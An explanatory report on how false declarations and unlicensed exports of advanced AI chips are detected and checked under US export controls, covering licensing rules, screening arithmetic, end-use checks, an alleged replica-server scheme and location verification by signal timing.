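# How false declarations and permit evasion are punished in AI chip export control

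## What an exporter of AI chips must declare

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets this permission, called a licence. BIS also writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022, those goods have included the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence.

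Officials cannot inspect every shipment or follow it to its final address, so they rely on the parties to the sale to declare what the goods are, where they are going and who will use them. Most enforcement cases over AI chips involve a false declaration on one of these points, a failure to apply for a required licence, or both.

### The controlled goods

The chips in question are processors such as Nvidia's H200, which cloud companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models. They mostly travel inside servers. The controls that BIS released on 7 October 2022, whose history the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts, therefore covered computers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves. BIS restated its reasons in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*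 (2026): computing power on this scale can train models that help a foreign military or intelligence service, for instance with weapons of mass destruction or cyber-espionage. (That document has "Super Intelligence" wherever other texts have "AI", because of an executive order on terminology.)

A controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code from a list attached to the EAR. AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers built around them under 4A090. Products already on the list for another reason, such as encryption, keep their old number and gain the suffix ".z" if they also meet the AI-chip criteria. One example, 5A992.z, appears in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

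Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, with a lower one for chips that have high performance for their area. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Nobody can read that figure off the casing, so BIS requires factories that fabricate or package advanced chips to presume that a chip from an unapproved designer falls under 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. Since November 2026, they have had fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

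### From sale to delivery

Suppose a manufacturer in California sells a server with eight H200s to a distributor in Singapore, for a data centre in Malaysia.

The first step is to classify the server. The manufacturer normally does this itself, using its own engineering data, and a mistake here carries into every later document.

Next the manufacturer asks the distributor who will hold and use the machine. The distributor answers with an end-user statement, a signed document with the user's name, address and intended use, and usually a promise not to resell without permission. The statement goes to the manufacturer and not to any government, but the manufacturer relies on it in its later filings. An amendment reprinted in vLex's *Foreign Trade Regulations* defines the end user as the entity abroad, known to the US seller at the time of export, that ultimately uses the goods, so a seller can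 honestly name the wrong end user.

Because the server is going to Malaysia, the manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. The application has boxes for the purchaser, any intermediate consignee (someone who handles the goods on the way), the ultimate consignee (who receives them), the end user, the ECCN, quantity, value and intended use. An applicant that attaches technical specifications marks a box to show it, according to the instructions on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations. For H200-class chips bound for China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires the applicant to satisfy BIS about its customers and about anyone who will use the chips remotely.

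When the server is ready to leave, the exporter or its agent files the customs declaration, which in the United States goes by the name of Electronic Export Information. The contents appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)*:

- the names and addresses of the parties
- the ECCN, where the rules require one
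- a customs code, from either Schedule B or the Harmonized Tariff Schedule
- the description, quantity and value of the goods
- the licence authority, meaning the licence or the legal ground for shipping without one.

The Census Bureau takes trade statistics from the filing, and BIS uses it for export control. Legally, the filing is a statement to the US government about the transaction. The customs code sorts goods by type for statistics and duty, and an AI server can share its code with an office server. The ECCN, the description and the value therefore have to distinguish the two. The value helps because an AI server costs many times as much as an office server.

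The ultimate consignee on the filing need not be the end user, so a truthful filing may name a distributor that is storing the goods. When goods go into storage abroad, the foreign buyer counts as the ultimate consignee, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If the owner intends to sell the goods during the voyage, the filer marks them as "To be Sold En Route" and corrects the record once the information is available.

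The server then travels with an invoice and an air waybill, the carrier's document describing the cargo. The exporter must also include a destination control statement to warn the recipient that US law restricts where the goods may go next. CustomsMobile's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* lists this duty. When the server arrives, an importer makes a new declaration to Malaysian customs under Malaysian law.

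### What can be false, and what can be missing

An exporter can falsely declare an item by giving the wrong ECCN, describing it vaguely, or understating its value or the number of chips. An AI server can then look like a machine that needs no licence.

A declaration of destination is false if it names a country where the goods will not stay. For example, the export papers describe a server correctly but give Malaysia as its destination, when someone in the supply chain has already arranged to send it on to China.

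A declaration can be correct about the item and the country but false about the end user. For example, a server may go to Malaysia and stay there, but the company named on the end-user statement is a front for another company or has an undisclosed Chinese parent. The falsehood still matters, because US rules depend on the user's ultimate parent as well as its address. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published red flags for sellers, including a reported end user whose premises turn out to be a legal office, a virtual office or a shipping company, and a customer whose address resembles that of a party on a US blacklist.

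An exporter can ship chips without a required licence and make no false declaration, for example when it is unclear whether a licence is needed. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Some requirements in that rule repeated older ones, and sellers could not be sure which of the older ones still applied, mainly for chips sold to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. BIS stated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that those sales needed a licence and had all along, because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a trade-law note, dates the requirement to 17 November 2023.

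It is unclear how many chips were exported in the meantime. One anonymous industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). An exporter could have declared every one of those shipments truthfully and still lacked a licence that BIS considers mandatory.

An exporter can also obtain a licence by naming a false end user, or misdescribe goods that need no licence. US law treats a false statement and an unlicensed export as separate violations, and one shipment can involve both.

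### Why US rules follow the goods

The EAR also cover re-export, which means sending controlled goods from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a country, which means a change of user or use without crossing a border. Both can need a licence from BIS, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. Without these rules, a buyer in Malaysia could lawfully send a licensed server on to China.

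Many of these goods never enter the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips and manufacturers assemble many of the servers in Asia. The United States regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made items under the EAR because they were made with American technology or software. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies this to advanced computing items when someone knows that the item is "destined to any location worldwide". BIS kept this part when it formally repealed most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster point out. A server that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Thai data centre is therefore subject to US law for its whole journey.

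Goods are in transit when they pass through a country on the way elsewhere. If they change vessel or aircraft there, this is usually called transshipment. Under the EAR, an export that will pass through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the second. A filing that names Malaysia as the destination is therefore false if the goods are already bound for China and only stop in Kuala Lumpur. Authorities in the transit country may see only transport documents, unless that country has its own rule, as Malaysia does for AI chips in transit.

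Free trade zones create a similar gap. In these areas, often beside a port or airport, companies can store, repack and reload goods without paying import duty and usually with fewer customs formalities. US export filings have a field for identifying the American zone that goods have left, and the EAR apply fully inside such zones. The EAR also make no exception for zones abroad, so a server shipped from a Malaysian zone to China is a re-export from Malaysia. But Malaysian customs officers may never have received a full import declaration for it.

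The information exporters give Washington does not automatically reach the importing country. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials lacked proper records of who was importing Nvidia's chips and that he had asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

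### Where an exporter needs a licence now

The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. An interim final rule is binding while the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule.

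The rule uses lettered country groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, which includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national-security or missile concerns.

| Destination or user | Licence position for advanced AI chips and servers |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and the rest of D:5 | Licence needed. For China and Macau, BIS considers H200-class chips case by case if the applicant meets set conditions, and presumes refusal for stronger ones. |
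| Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate | Licence needed since November 2023. BIS presumes refusal when they are outside D:5 and Macau. |
| D:1 and D:4 countries | Licence needed again since 19 November 2026, after the period of non-enforcement. |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence needed since 19 November 2026, except for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the exporter files reports. |
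| Data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in D:5 or Macau | Licence needed since 19 November 2026. BIS decides case by case. |
| Parties on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign companies | Licence needed, and usually refused. |

The January 2026 policy defines the H200 class as chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Earlier BIS guidance exempted D:1 and D:4 countries that also appear in group A:5 or A:6, which are lists of US partners.

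BIS added the five countries because it sees in them "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning delivery to a place or user other than the declared one. Because the rule makes an exception for American companies, whether a licence is needed depends on who the buyer is. If Microsoft orders a rack of H200 servers for a site in Malaysia, the exporter needs no licence under this part of the rule but has to file reports, monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. If a Malaysian company orders the same rack for the building next door, its supplier needs a licence. An industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects this difference to favour American cloud providers over Thai ones. The difference also gives a dishonest buyer a new reason to misstate its parent company.

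The control on data centres narrows a long-standing exemption without abolishing it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips abroad that nobody could lawfully ship to it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in D:5 or Macau. At about 15,800 per H200, the threshold is roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers of the kind in the example above. Operators must add together sites linked to work as one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

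The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later takes on such customers and crosses the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable.

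Data-centre operators therefore now have to look at their customers to identify the end user. The Nation Thailand's source says that providers will have to establish who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the capacity, and whether the customer passes its access on to another business.

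## How authorities find false declarations before chips leave

The seller's staff have the first chance to notice a false declaration, because they deal with the buyer before any official hears of the sale. The bank that handles the buyer's payment has the next chance. Customs software then checks the export filing, and an officer may open the crate before the carrier loads it. Authorities can also receive a tip at any point in this process.

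### Warning signs at the seller

In the earlier example, a Californian manufacturer sells a server with eight H200s to a distributor in Singapore, for a data centre in Malaysia. The manufacturer has the order, the end-user statement and whatever it can find out about the two companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs to help sellers judge this information.

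Some warning signs concern the customer's history. BIS advises sellers to look more closely at a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or whose purchases have risen sharply since. It also advises them to check when the company was founded. These signs are easy to check, but they are weak evidence because the AI boom started at about the same time as the controls, and many honest cloud companies did not exist in 2022.

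Signs about the premises are stronger. A home address is suspicious if the order is too large for personal use, and so is a consignee such as a mail centre or a retailer outside the electronics trade. BIS also wants the data centre to affirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers. It recommends that sellers visit the site or send an independent auditor, and that they check more closely if the data centre has 10 megawatts or more for such servers. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run almost a thousand of them. In November 2026, BIS set a licence threshold for data centres of about 95 such servers, which draw only about one megawatt. A seller that checks only the largest sites closely could therefore miss some that now need a licence.

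Other signs are inconsistencies in the customer's information. Its telephone number may belong to a different country from its address, its line of business may not fit the order, or the English version of its website may differ from the Chinese one. A customer may also refuse to say where its parent company is headquartered, which the seller must know to tell whether the sale needs a licence.

A seller that sees a warning sign should ask for an explanation and documents. It must not go ahead with the sale if it knows that a violation is about to occur, and it must not avoid finding out in order to keep the sale. But the guidance does not require it to report the customer to BIS, so a buyer that one seller turns away can try another.

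The seller loses revenue when it refuses an order, and it may know only the first of several successive buyers. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*).

### Names on lists

Sellers, banks and customs officers compare the names and addresses in a transaction with government lists of restricted parties, such as the Entity List. Software does most of this work by looking for exact and near matches. A person then decides whether the "Huaxin Trading" on the invoice is the one on the list or one of many companies with a similar name.

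List checks find parties that use their own names. Coastal PVA Technology, a California company, sold brushes for use in chip factories to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, and shipped some of them directly. Kharon reports that, according to BIS, Coastal had no formal compliance procedures and did not know it needed a licence. Any list check by Coastal would have found SMIC.

An alias is harder to find. In July 2025 the design-software company Cadence admitted to violations involving a customer called Central South CAD Center. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, BIS stated that Cadence had "reason to know" that this was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. The alias was not on the list, so somebody had to connect it to the university.

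Chinese names add another difficulty because one company can appear under several English versions of its name. Exporters used to be able to require a Chinese distributor to disclose its customers' full names in Chinese and English. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer whom Kharon interviewed, expects this to become harder because Beijing has instructed Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions.

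Screening can also miss companies that listed parties own. For most of its history, the Entity List covered only the companies named on it, not their subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold at least half. BIS suspended the rule less than two months later, during trade talks with China, and set 10 November 2026 as the new start date. In mid-2026 Miller & Chevalier expected the rule to return on that date unless the talks delayed it again. Even with such a rule, screening software depends on accurate ownership records, so it would not flag a shell company registered last month with a stand-in as its owner.

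### Suspicious payments

Banks see who actually pays. In the United States, they must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, when a transaction above a low threshold looks like part of a crime. Since 2022, FinCEN and BIS have issued joint notices on how export-control evasion appears in bank records, and have asked banks to include a specific phrase in their reports so investigators can find them.

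Suppose the distributor in Singapore pays for the server with money that arrived the day before from an unrelated company in Hong Kong. The end-user statement names a Malaysian data centre, but the payment suggests that someone else is the real buyer. A new company that receives millions of dollars and passes almost all of it on would raise the same suspicion.

The bank may not tell its customer about the report. Investigators can search the reports by name and use them to start a case or add evidence to one.

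Bank reports to FinCEN are a slow way to stop a particular shipment. A bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects suspicious facts, and the server may leave within hours of payment. The bank also often sees only the transfer, and unless it finances the sale, it may have no invoice or description of the goods. If neither the payer nor the seller uses a bank that must report to FinCEN, the report goes to another country's authority or is never filed.

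### The export filing

Before the server leaves California, the exporter or its agent submits the Electronic Export Information. The deadline is normally two hours before departure for air cargo and 24 hours before loading for sea cargo. The government's filing system rejects entries with missing fields or invalid codes. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) then runs the data through targeting software, which checks the parties against lists and the shipment against patterns that officers have marked as risky.

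Mismatched details in a filing can reveal a false description, such as a high value for ordinary goods. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, puts one cloud company's imports at $4.6 billion for at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $34,000 per chip, or some $270,000 for a server with eight. An exporter who describes such a server as "computer parts" and declares its real value gives CBP a reason to check the shipment. If the declared value is low, the weight may still not fit the description, since the server weighs well over 100 kilograms. The route can also look wrong, for example when the goods detour through a country with no connection to the buyer.

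If the software flags the filing, an officer can clear it after reading the documents, ask the exporter for more documents, or have the cargo held. The officer may also ask BIS whether the goods need a licence.

These checks compare the exporter's statements with one another and with what the government already knows. If the item, weight and value are correct and only the final destination is false, the filing contains no mismatch. CBP also receives a filing only when goods leave the United States. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia is subject to US licensing rules, but its exporter files the declaration with Taiwanese customs.

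### Why most flagged shipments are honest

Screening also has an arithmetic limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 1,000 shipments has a false declaration, and that a screen flags 90% of those shipments and 2% of the honest ones.

Out of 100,000 shipments, 100 are false and the screen flags 90 of them. The other 99,900 are honest, and the screen flags 2% of those, or 1,998. Officers therefore have 2,088 flagged shipments to look at, of which 90 are false. That is about 4%:

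(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

The screen is accurate by most standards, yet 96% of the shipments it flags are honestly declared, because honest declarations far outnumber false ones. If an officer takes four hours to check each flagged shipment, checking them all takes about 8,350 hours, or 93 hours for every falsely declared shipment among them. The screen fails to flag another ten falsely declared shipments.

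The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Hypothetical case, per 100,000 shipments | Flagged | False among them | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 2,088 | 90 | 4% |
| The screen flags every false shipment | 2,098 | 100 | 5% |
| The screen flags 0.5% of honest shipments instead of 2% | about 590 | 90 | 15% |
| 1 in 50 shipments is false instead of 1 in 1,000 | 3,760 | 1,800 | 48% |

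Officers gain most from screening a group of shipments in which false declarations are common, which is why information about a particular route, product or buyer is so valuable. Reducing false alarms also helps much more than making the screen more sensitive, which makes little difference.

A second check on the flagged shipments also helps, but only if it uses different information from the first. A new company often has no website, no purchase history and a virtual office simply because it is new, so these three warning signs are not independent evidence.

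More staff would let BIS follow up more leads. Its enforcement budget rose by $44 million for the 2026 financial year, and it has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier.

### Opening the crate

An officer who inspects the cargo can X-ray it, open it, and compare the model and serial numbers with the invoice. If the papers describe an office server but the crate contains eight H200s, the declaration is false, and CBP can detain or seize the goods. Customs officers and BIS can also order a carrier to unload cargo or bring it back.

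An inspection is much less useful when the lie concerns the destination or the end user. A server that will stay in Malaysia looks the same as one that someone plans to send on to China, so an officer can confirm every line of the invoice and still release a shipment that will be diverted. In the hypothetical example, opening all 2,088 crates would expose all 90 false declarations only if every one concerned the contents.

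Officials can also stop shipments to a suspect customer without opening them. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments from the American server maker Super Micro to one of its customers long before prosecutors publicly alleged that the customer was passing servers on to China.

Countries along the route can inspect shipments themselves, as Malaysia did before the seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). If Malaysian officials monitor every shipment, they don't have to choose which ones to inspect, but they need far more staff and still have to learn that a shipment contains Nvidia chips.

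### Tips and reports

People inside a scheme may tip off authorities about things that no document shows. A warehouse worker might see that the servers are always sent elsewhere, or a sales manager might read messages about the real customer. A tip also makes rare false declarations much easier to find, because it identifies one buyer or shipment among thousands. For example, an anonymous tip led to the Singapore fraud case.

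The United States may begin to pay for such information. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a reward programme at BIS. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. At those rates, the $252 million that Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay in February 2026 would have meant an award of $25 million to $76 million.

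Foreigners could claim a reward too, which matters because many likely witnesses work in Asia. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, though BIS could require them to identify themselves before it paid. They would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would update the whistleblower at least every 90 days.

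The bill covers goods that are "about to be exported", but BIS would have to act well before the 60-day deadline to stop a server due to leave the next day.

The bill would generally give no reward to people who learn of a violation through compliance or audit work, though they are often the ones who read the end-user statements. It makes exceptions, for instance if they told their superiors at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation.

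Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). It was still pending in the House of Representatives on 11 June 2026, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a page on the law firm site whistleblower.law. The bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

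The chip whistleblower programme is modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator. IAPS's *Issue Brief* says the SEC programme helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties in a decade, and predicts that the chip version would probably pay for itself. The comparison works best for large exporters. The SEC mostly deals with companies and professionals that have assets in the United States, whereas a shell company in Asia may never pay its fine, leaving the whistleblower with no reward because rewards are a share of the money collected.

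Companies can also report their own violations through a formal BIS procedure, but they first have to discover them. TechInsights, an independent research firm, found that a Huawei AI chip appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and told TSMC, which reported it to the US authorities. By then, according to Lawfare, millions of chips had gone to China.

A good tip is useful only if an agency follows it up. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had held back investigations. One source said cases "died inside Commerce", and department investigators reportedly turned to the FBI.

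Nobody knows what share of smuggling these methods uncover. Epoch AI assume about 25%, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their figure counts schemes that investigators or journalists discovered afterwards and leaves out attempts known to have failed, so it does not measure how many shipments officials stop before departure. Epoch AI point out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender once can expose all their earlier shipments.

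### Comparing two countries' trade records

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's. A large difference between the two figures may mean that someone made a false declaration on one side.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made this method well known in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). They compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Importers had a reason to lie to Chinese customs because they owed tax there. They found that the gap between the two records widened by about 3% for each additional percentage point of tax. They also found signs that importers were declaring heavily taxed goods as similar goods taxed at a lower rate.

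Trade records almost never agree, so a gap between them is weak evidence of evasion by itself. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually do not. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and two customs services may put the same machine under different codes. Goods that pass through a third place add to the mismatch. Trade through Hong Kong, for instance, has traditionally made US imports from China look larger than China's recorded exports to the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. None of these causes should make the gap grow steadily with the tax rate, which is why Fisman and Wei's result points to evasion.

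Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind for AI servers. The available figures come from only one side of the trade. Tom's Hardware reported a 366% surge in chip shipments to Malaysia in early 2025, based on Taiwan's export records. Its article *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* cites Taiwanese data showing $2.74 billion of graphics processors going to Malaysia in April 2025. Diversion to China could explain part of the increase, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and buyers had good reason to stock up before 15 May, when companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule.

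Comparing US and Chinese trade records to find smuggled AI servers would be difficult because these servers can share a customs code with ordinary ones, so the statistics mix the two. Totals for all goods don't help either, because the normal gap between the two countries' records is too large. The Council on Foreign Relations put it at 1.3% for 2018 to 2024. The United States imported more than $400 billion of goods from China in each of those years, so the gap comes to over $5 billion a year, while the largest US chip-smuggling indictment so far concerns $2.5 billion of servers.

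The comparison also has to cover the leg of the journey where the smuggling happens. If a server really goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and someone then smuggles it to China, the Taiwanese and Malaysian records can match. A gap would more likely appear between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia. The smuggler has a reason to hide the server from Malaysian customs, but the importer in China has less to hide because, as Epoch AI notes, selling it there is legal.

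Customs officers can use trade statistics to choose which routes to screen more closely, even though the statistics come out weeks after the goods have moved and do not identify the shipper.

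## How authorities check where chips are after delivery

Authorities cannot track a particular server through trade statistics, so after delivery somebody has to locate the machine itself. Officials can visit the site, or the seller can send auditors. A computer can also estimate a chip's distance by timing its reply to a signal.

### Visits by officials

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient the exporter named. BIS makes some checks before it decides on a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business that could use the goods, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and stayed there.

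BIS chooses which companies to visit. Its licensing staff may want a check if an application looks doubtful, and its enforcement agents may want one after a tip or an odd export filing. BIS export control officers posted to American embassies and consulates make many of the visits. Agents travelling from the United States make others, and embassy trade staff help in countries that have no officer.

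None of these people can enter a building in Malaysia unless the company lets them in and the host government allows the visit. China is stricter than most countries, because its commerce ministry arranges each check and sends an official along. In October 2022 BIS announced deadlines for getting such permission. If a government has not allowed a check within 60 days, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS could not confirm as genuine. After another 60 days without a check, it starts to move the company to the Entity List. The policy seems to have had some effect, since in December 2022 BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry had cooperated with checks.

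Suppose an officer visits the Malaysian data centre that should have received the server with eight H200s. The officer brings the licence, the export filing, the invoice and the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. The officer first has to find the server, count the chips and compare the model and serial numbers with the papers. The officer then asks what the machine does and who uses it, and may want to see customer contracts, electricity bills or maintenance records. The server may be missing for an honest reason, such as a return to the manufacturer for repair, but the company should have documents to show this.

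After an unfavourable check, BIS can refuse a pending licence, warn the exporter to stop shipping, put the company it checked on a list or open an investigation. The Unverified List by itself does little for AI chips. It mainly removes licence exemptions and makes the buyer sign an extra statement for goods that need no licence, but an H200 for a Malaysian company now needs a licence anyway. The Entity List is a much heavier penalty because it normally restricts everything under the EAR that the company might buy.

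BIS also has more influence before a sale than after it. A buyer has a strong reason to allow a visit while it is waiting for a licence, but it can stall once it has its servers. The licence requirement of November 2026 therefore lets BIS insist on a visit in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand before the goods leave.

BIS may not have the staff to make many such visits. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and the one in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. BIS completed more than 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 financial year, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If the officer in Singapore made two checks a week, the whole region would get about 100 a year. These figures predate the 2026 budget increase, which BIS could use to post more officers.

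### Audits by the seller

The manufacturer can send its own staff to inspect the servers. It does not need the host government's approval for an ordinary business visit, and it can write a right of inspection into the sales contract. An engineer who built the server will notice a wrong cable or an empty slot that a customs official might miss. The manufacturer can also check its service records to see which machines customers have requested software updates or spare parts for, and it is unusual for a customer that has bought a thousand servers never to report a fault.

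A seller can lose a profitable customer if an audit finds problems, and the sales staff who know that customer best may earn commission on its next order. Even an independent auditor is paid by the seller and usually works from a list of serial numbers and an address that the seller supplies.

A seller's audit has no official consequence by itself. The seller can stop deliveries, cancel support and report its findings to BIS, which then decides whether to act.

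### Replicas in a rented warehouse

One American prosecution describes how both kinds of visit can go wrong. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer, Super Micro, in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of Super Micro. The defendants are presumed innocent.

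Prosecutors allege that when the manufacturer's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. Some of the replicas were later set up in a rented warehouse, with matching labels and serial numbers, for a Commerce Department inspection. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not give the result.

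If the allegations are true, the people at the warehouse knew that a visit was coming and had time to prepare for it. Short notice would have made that harder. A seller can put short-notice visits into its contracts, but officials who need a foreign government's consent can seldom arrive unannounced, and each extra office that handles the request could leak the plan. In this case a senior person at the manufacturer was allegedly part of the scheme, so word of even a surprise audit might have reached the warehouse unless the compliance team kept its timetable from its own colleagues in sales.

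An announced visit can still produce evidence. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for the Commerce inspection, and the pictures are now part of the case.

The episode also shows that a serial number on a label is weak evidence of a server's identity, because the label can be moved to another machine. A better test is to switch the server on and authenticate its chips electronically. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips hold a secret key that is very hard to extract. The auditor's computer sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica cannot produce the signature because it has no key.

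Auditors could check for replicas by testing a random sample of servers, as long as they, and not the customer, choose which ones to test. If 10% of the servers in a large warehouse were replicas, testing 22 would find at least one replica about 90% of the time, because the chance that all 22 are real is 0.9²², or about 10%. If nearly all the servers were replicas, as prosecutors say of this case, testing one or two would be enough.

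The test is hard to run in a warehouse, because an ordinary storage room lacks the power supply that such a server needs. Auditors could take a few machines to a suitable site. They could also ask why a company has left thousands of expensive servers in boxes.

An audit can also come too late. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about three months before the manufacturer's audit. A perfect audit in August would have exposed the buyer and stopped later orders, but it would not have brought those servers back.

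### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification uses technical methods to confirm roughly where a chip is after its sale. GPS works poorly in data centres because satellite signals barely reach the racks and are easy to fake. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since traffic can pass through another country. Most proposals therefore time a signal's round trip to the chip, because the speed of light limits how far the signal can have travelled in that time.

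A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it has covered at most about 3,000 km, so the chip is no more than about 1,500 km away. In glass, light travels only about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the signal went through optical fibre all the way, the limit falls to about 1,000 km.

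| Round-trip time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

The figures based on the full speed of light are safer to enforce, because part of the route may be a radio or satellite link, where signals travel at almost that speed.

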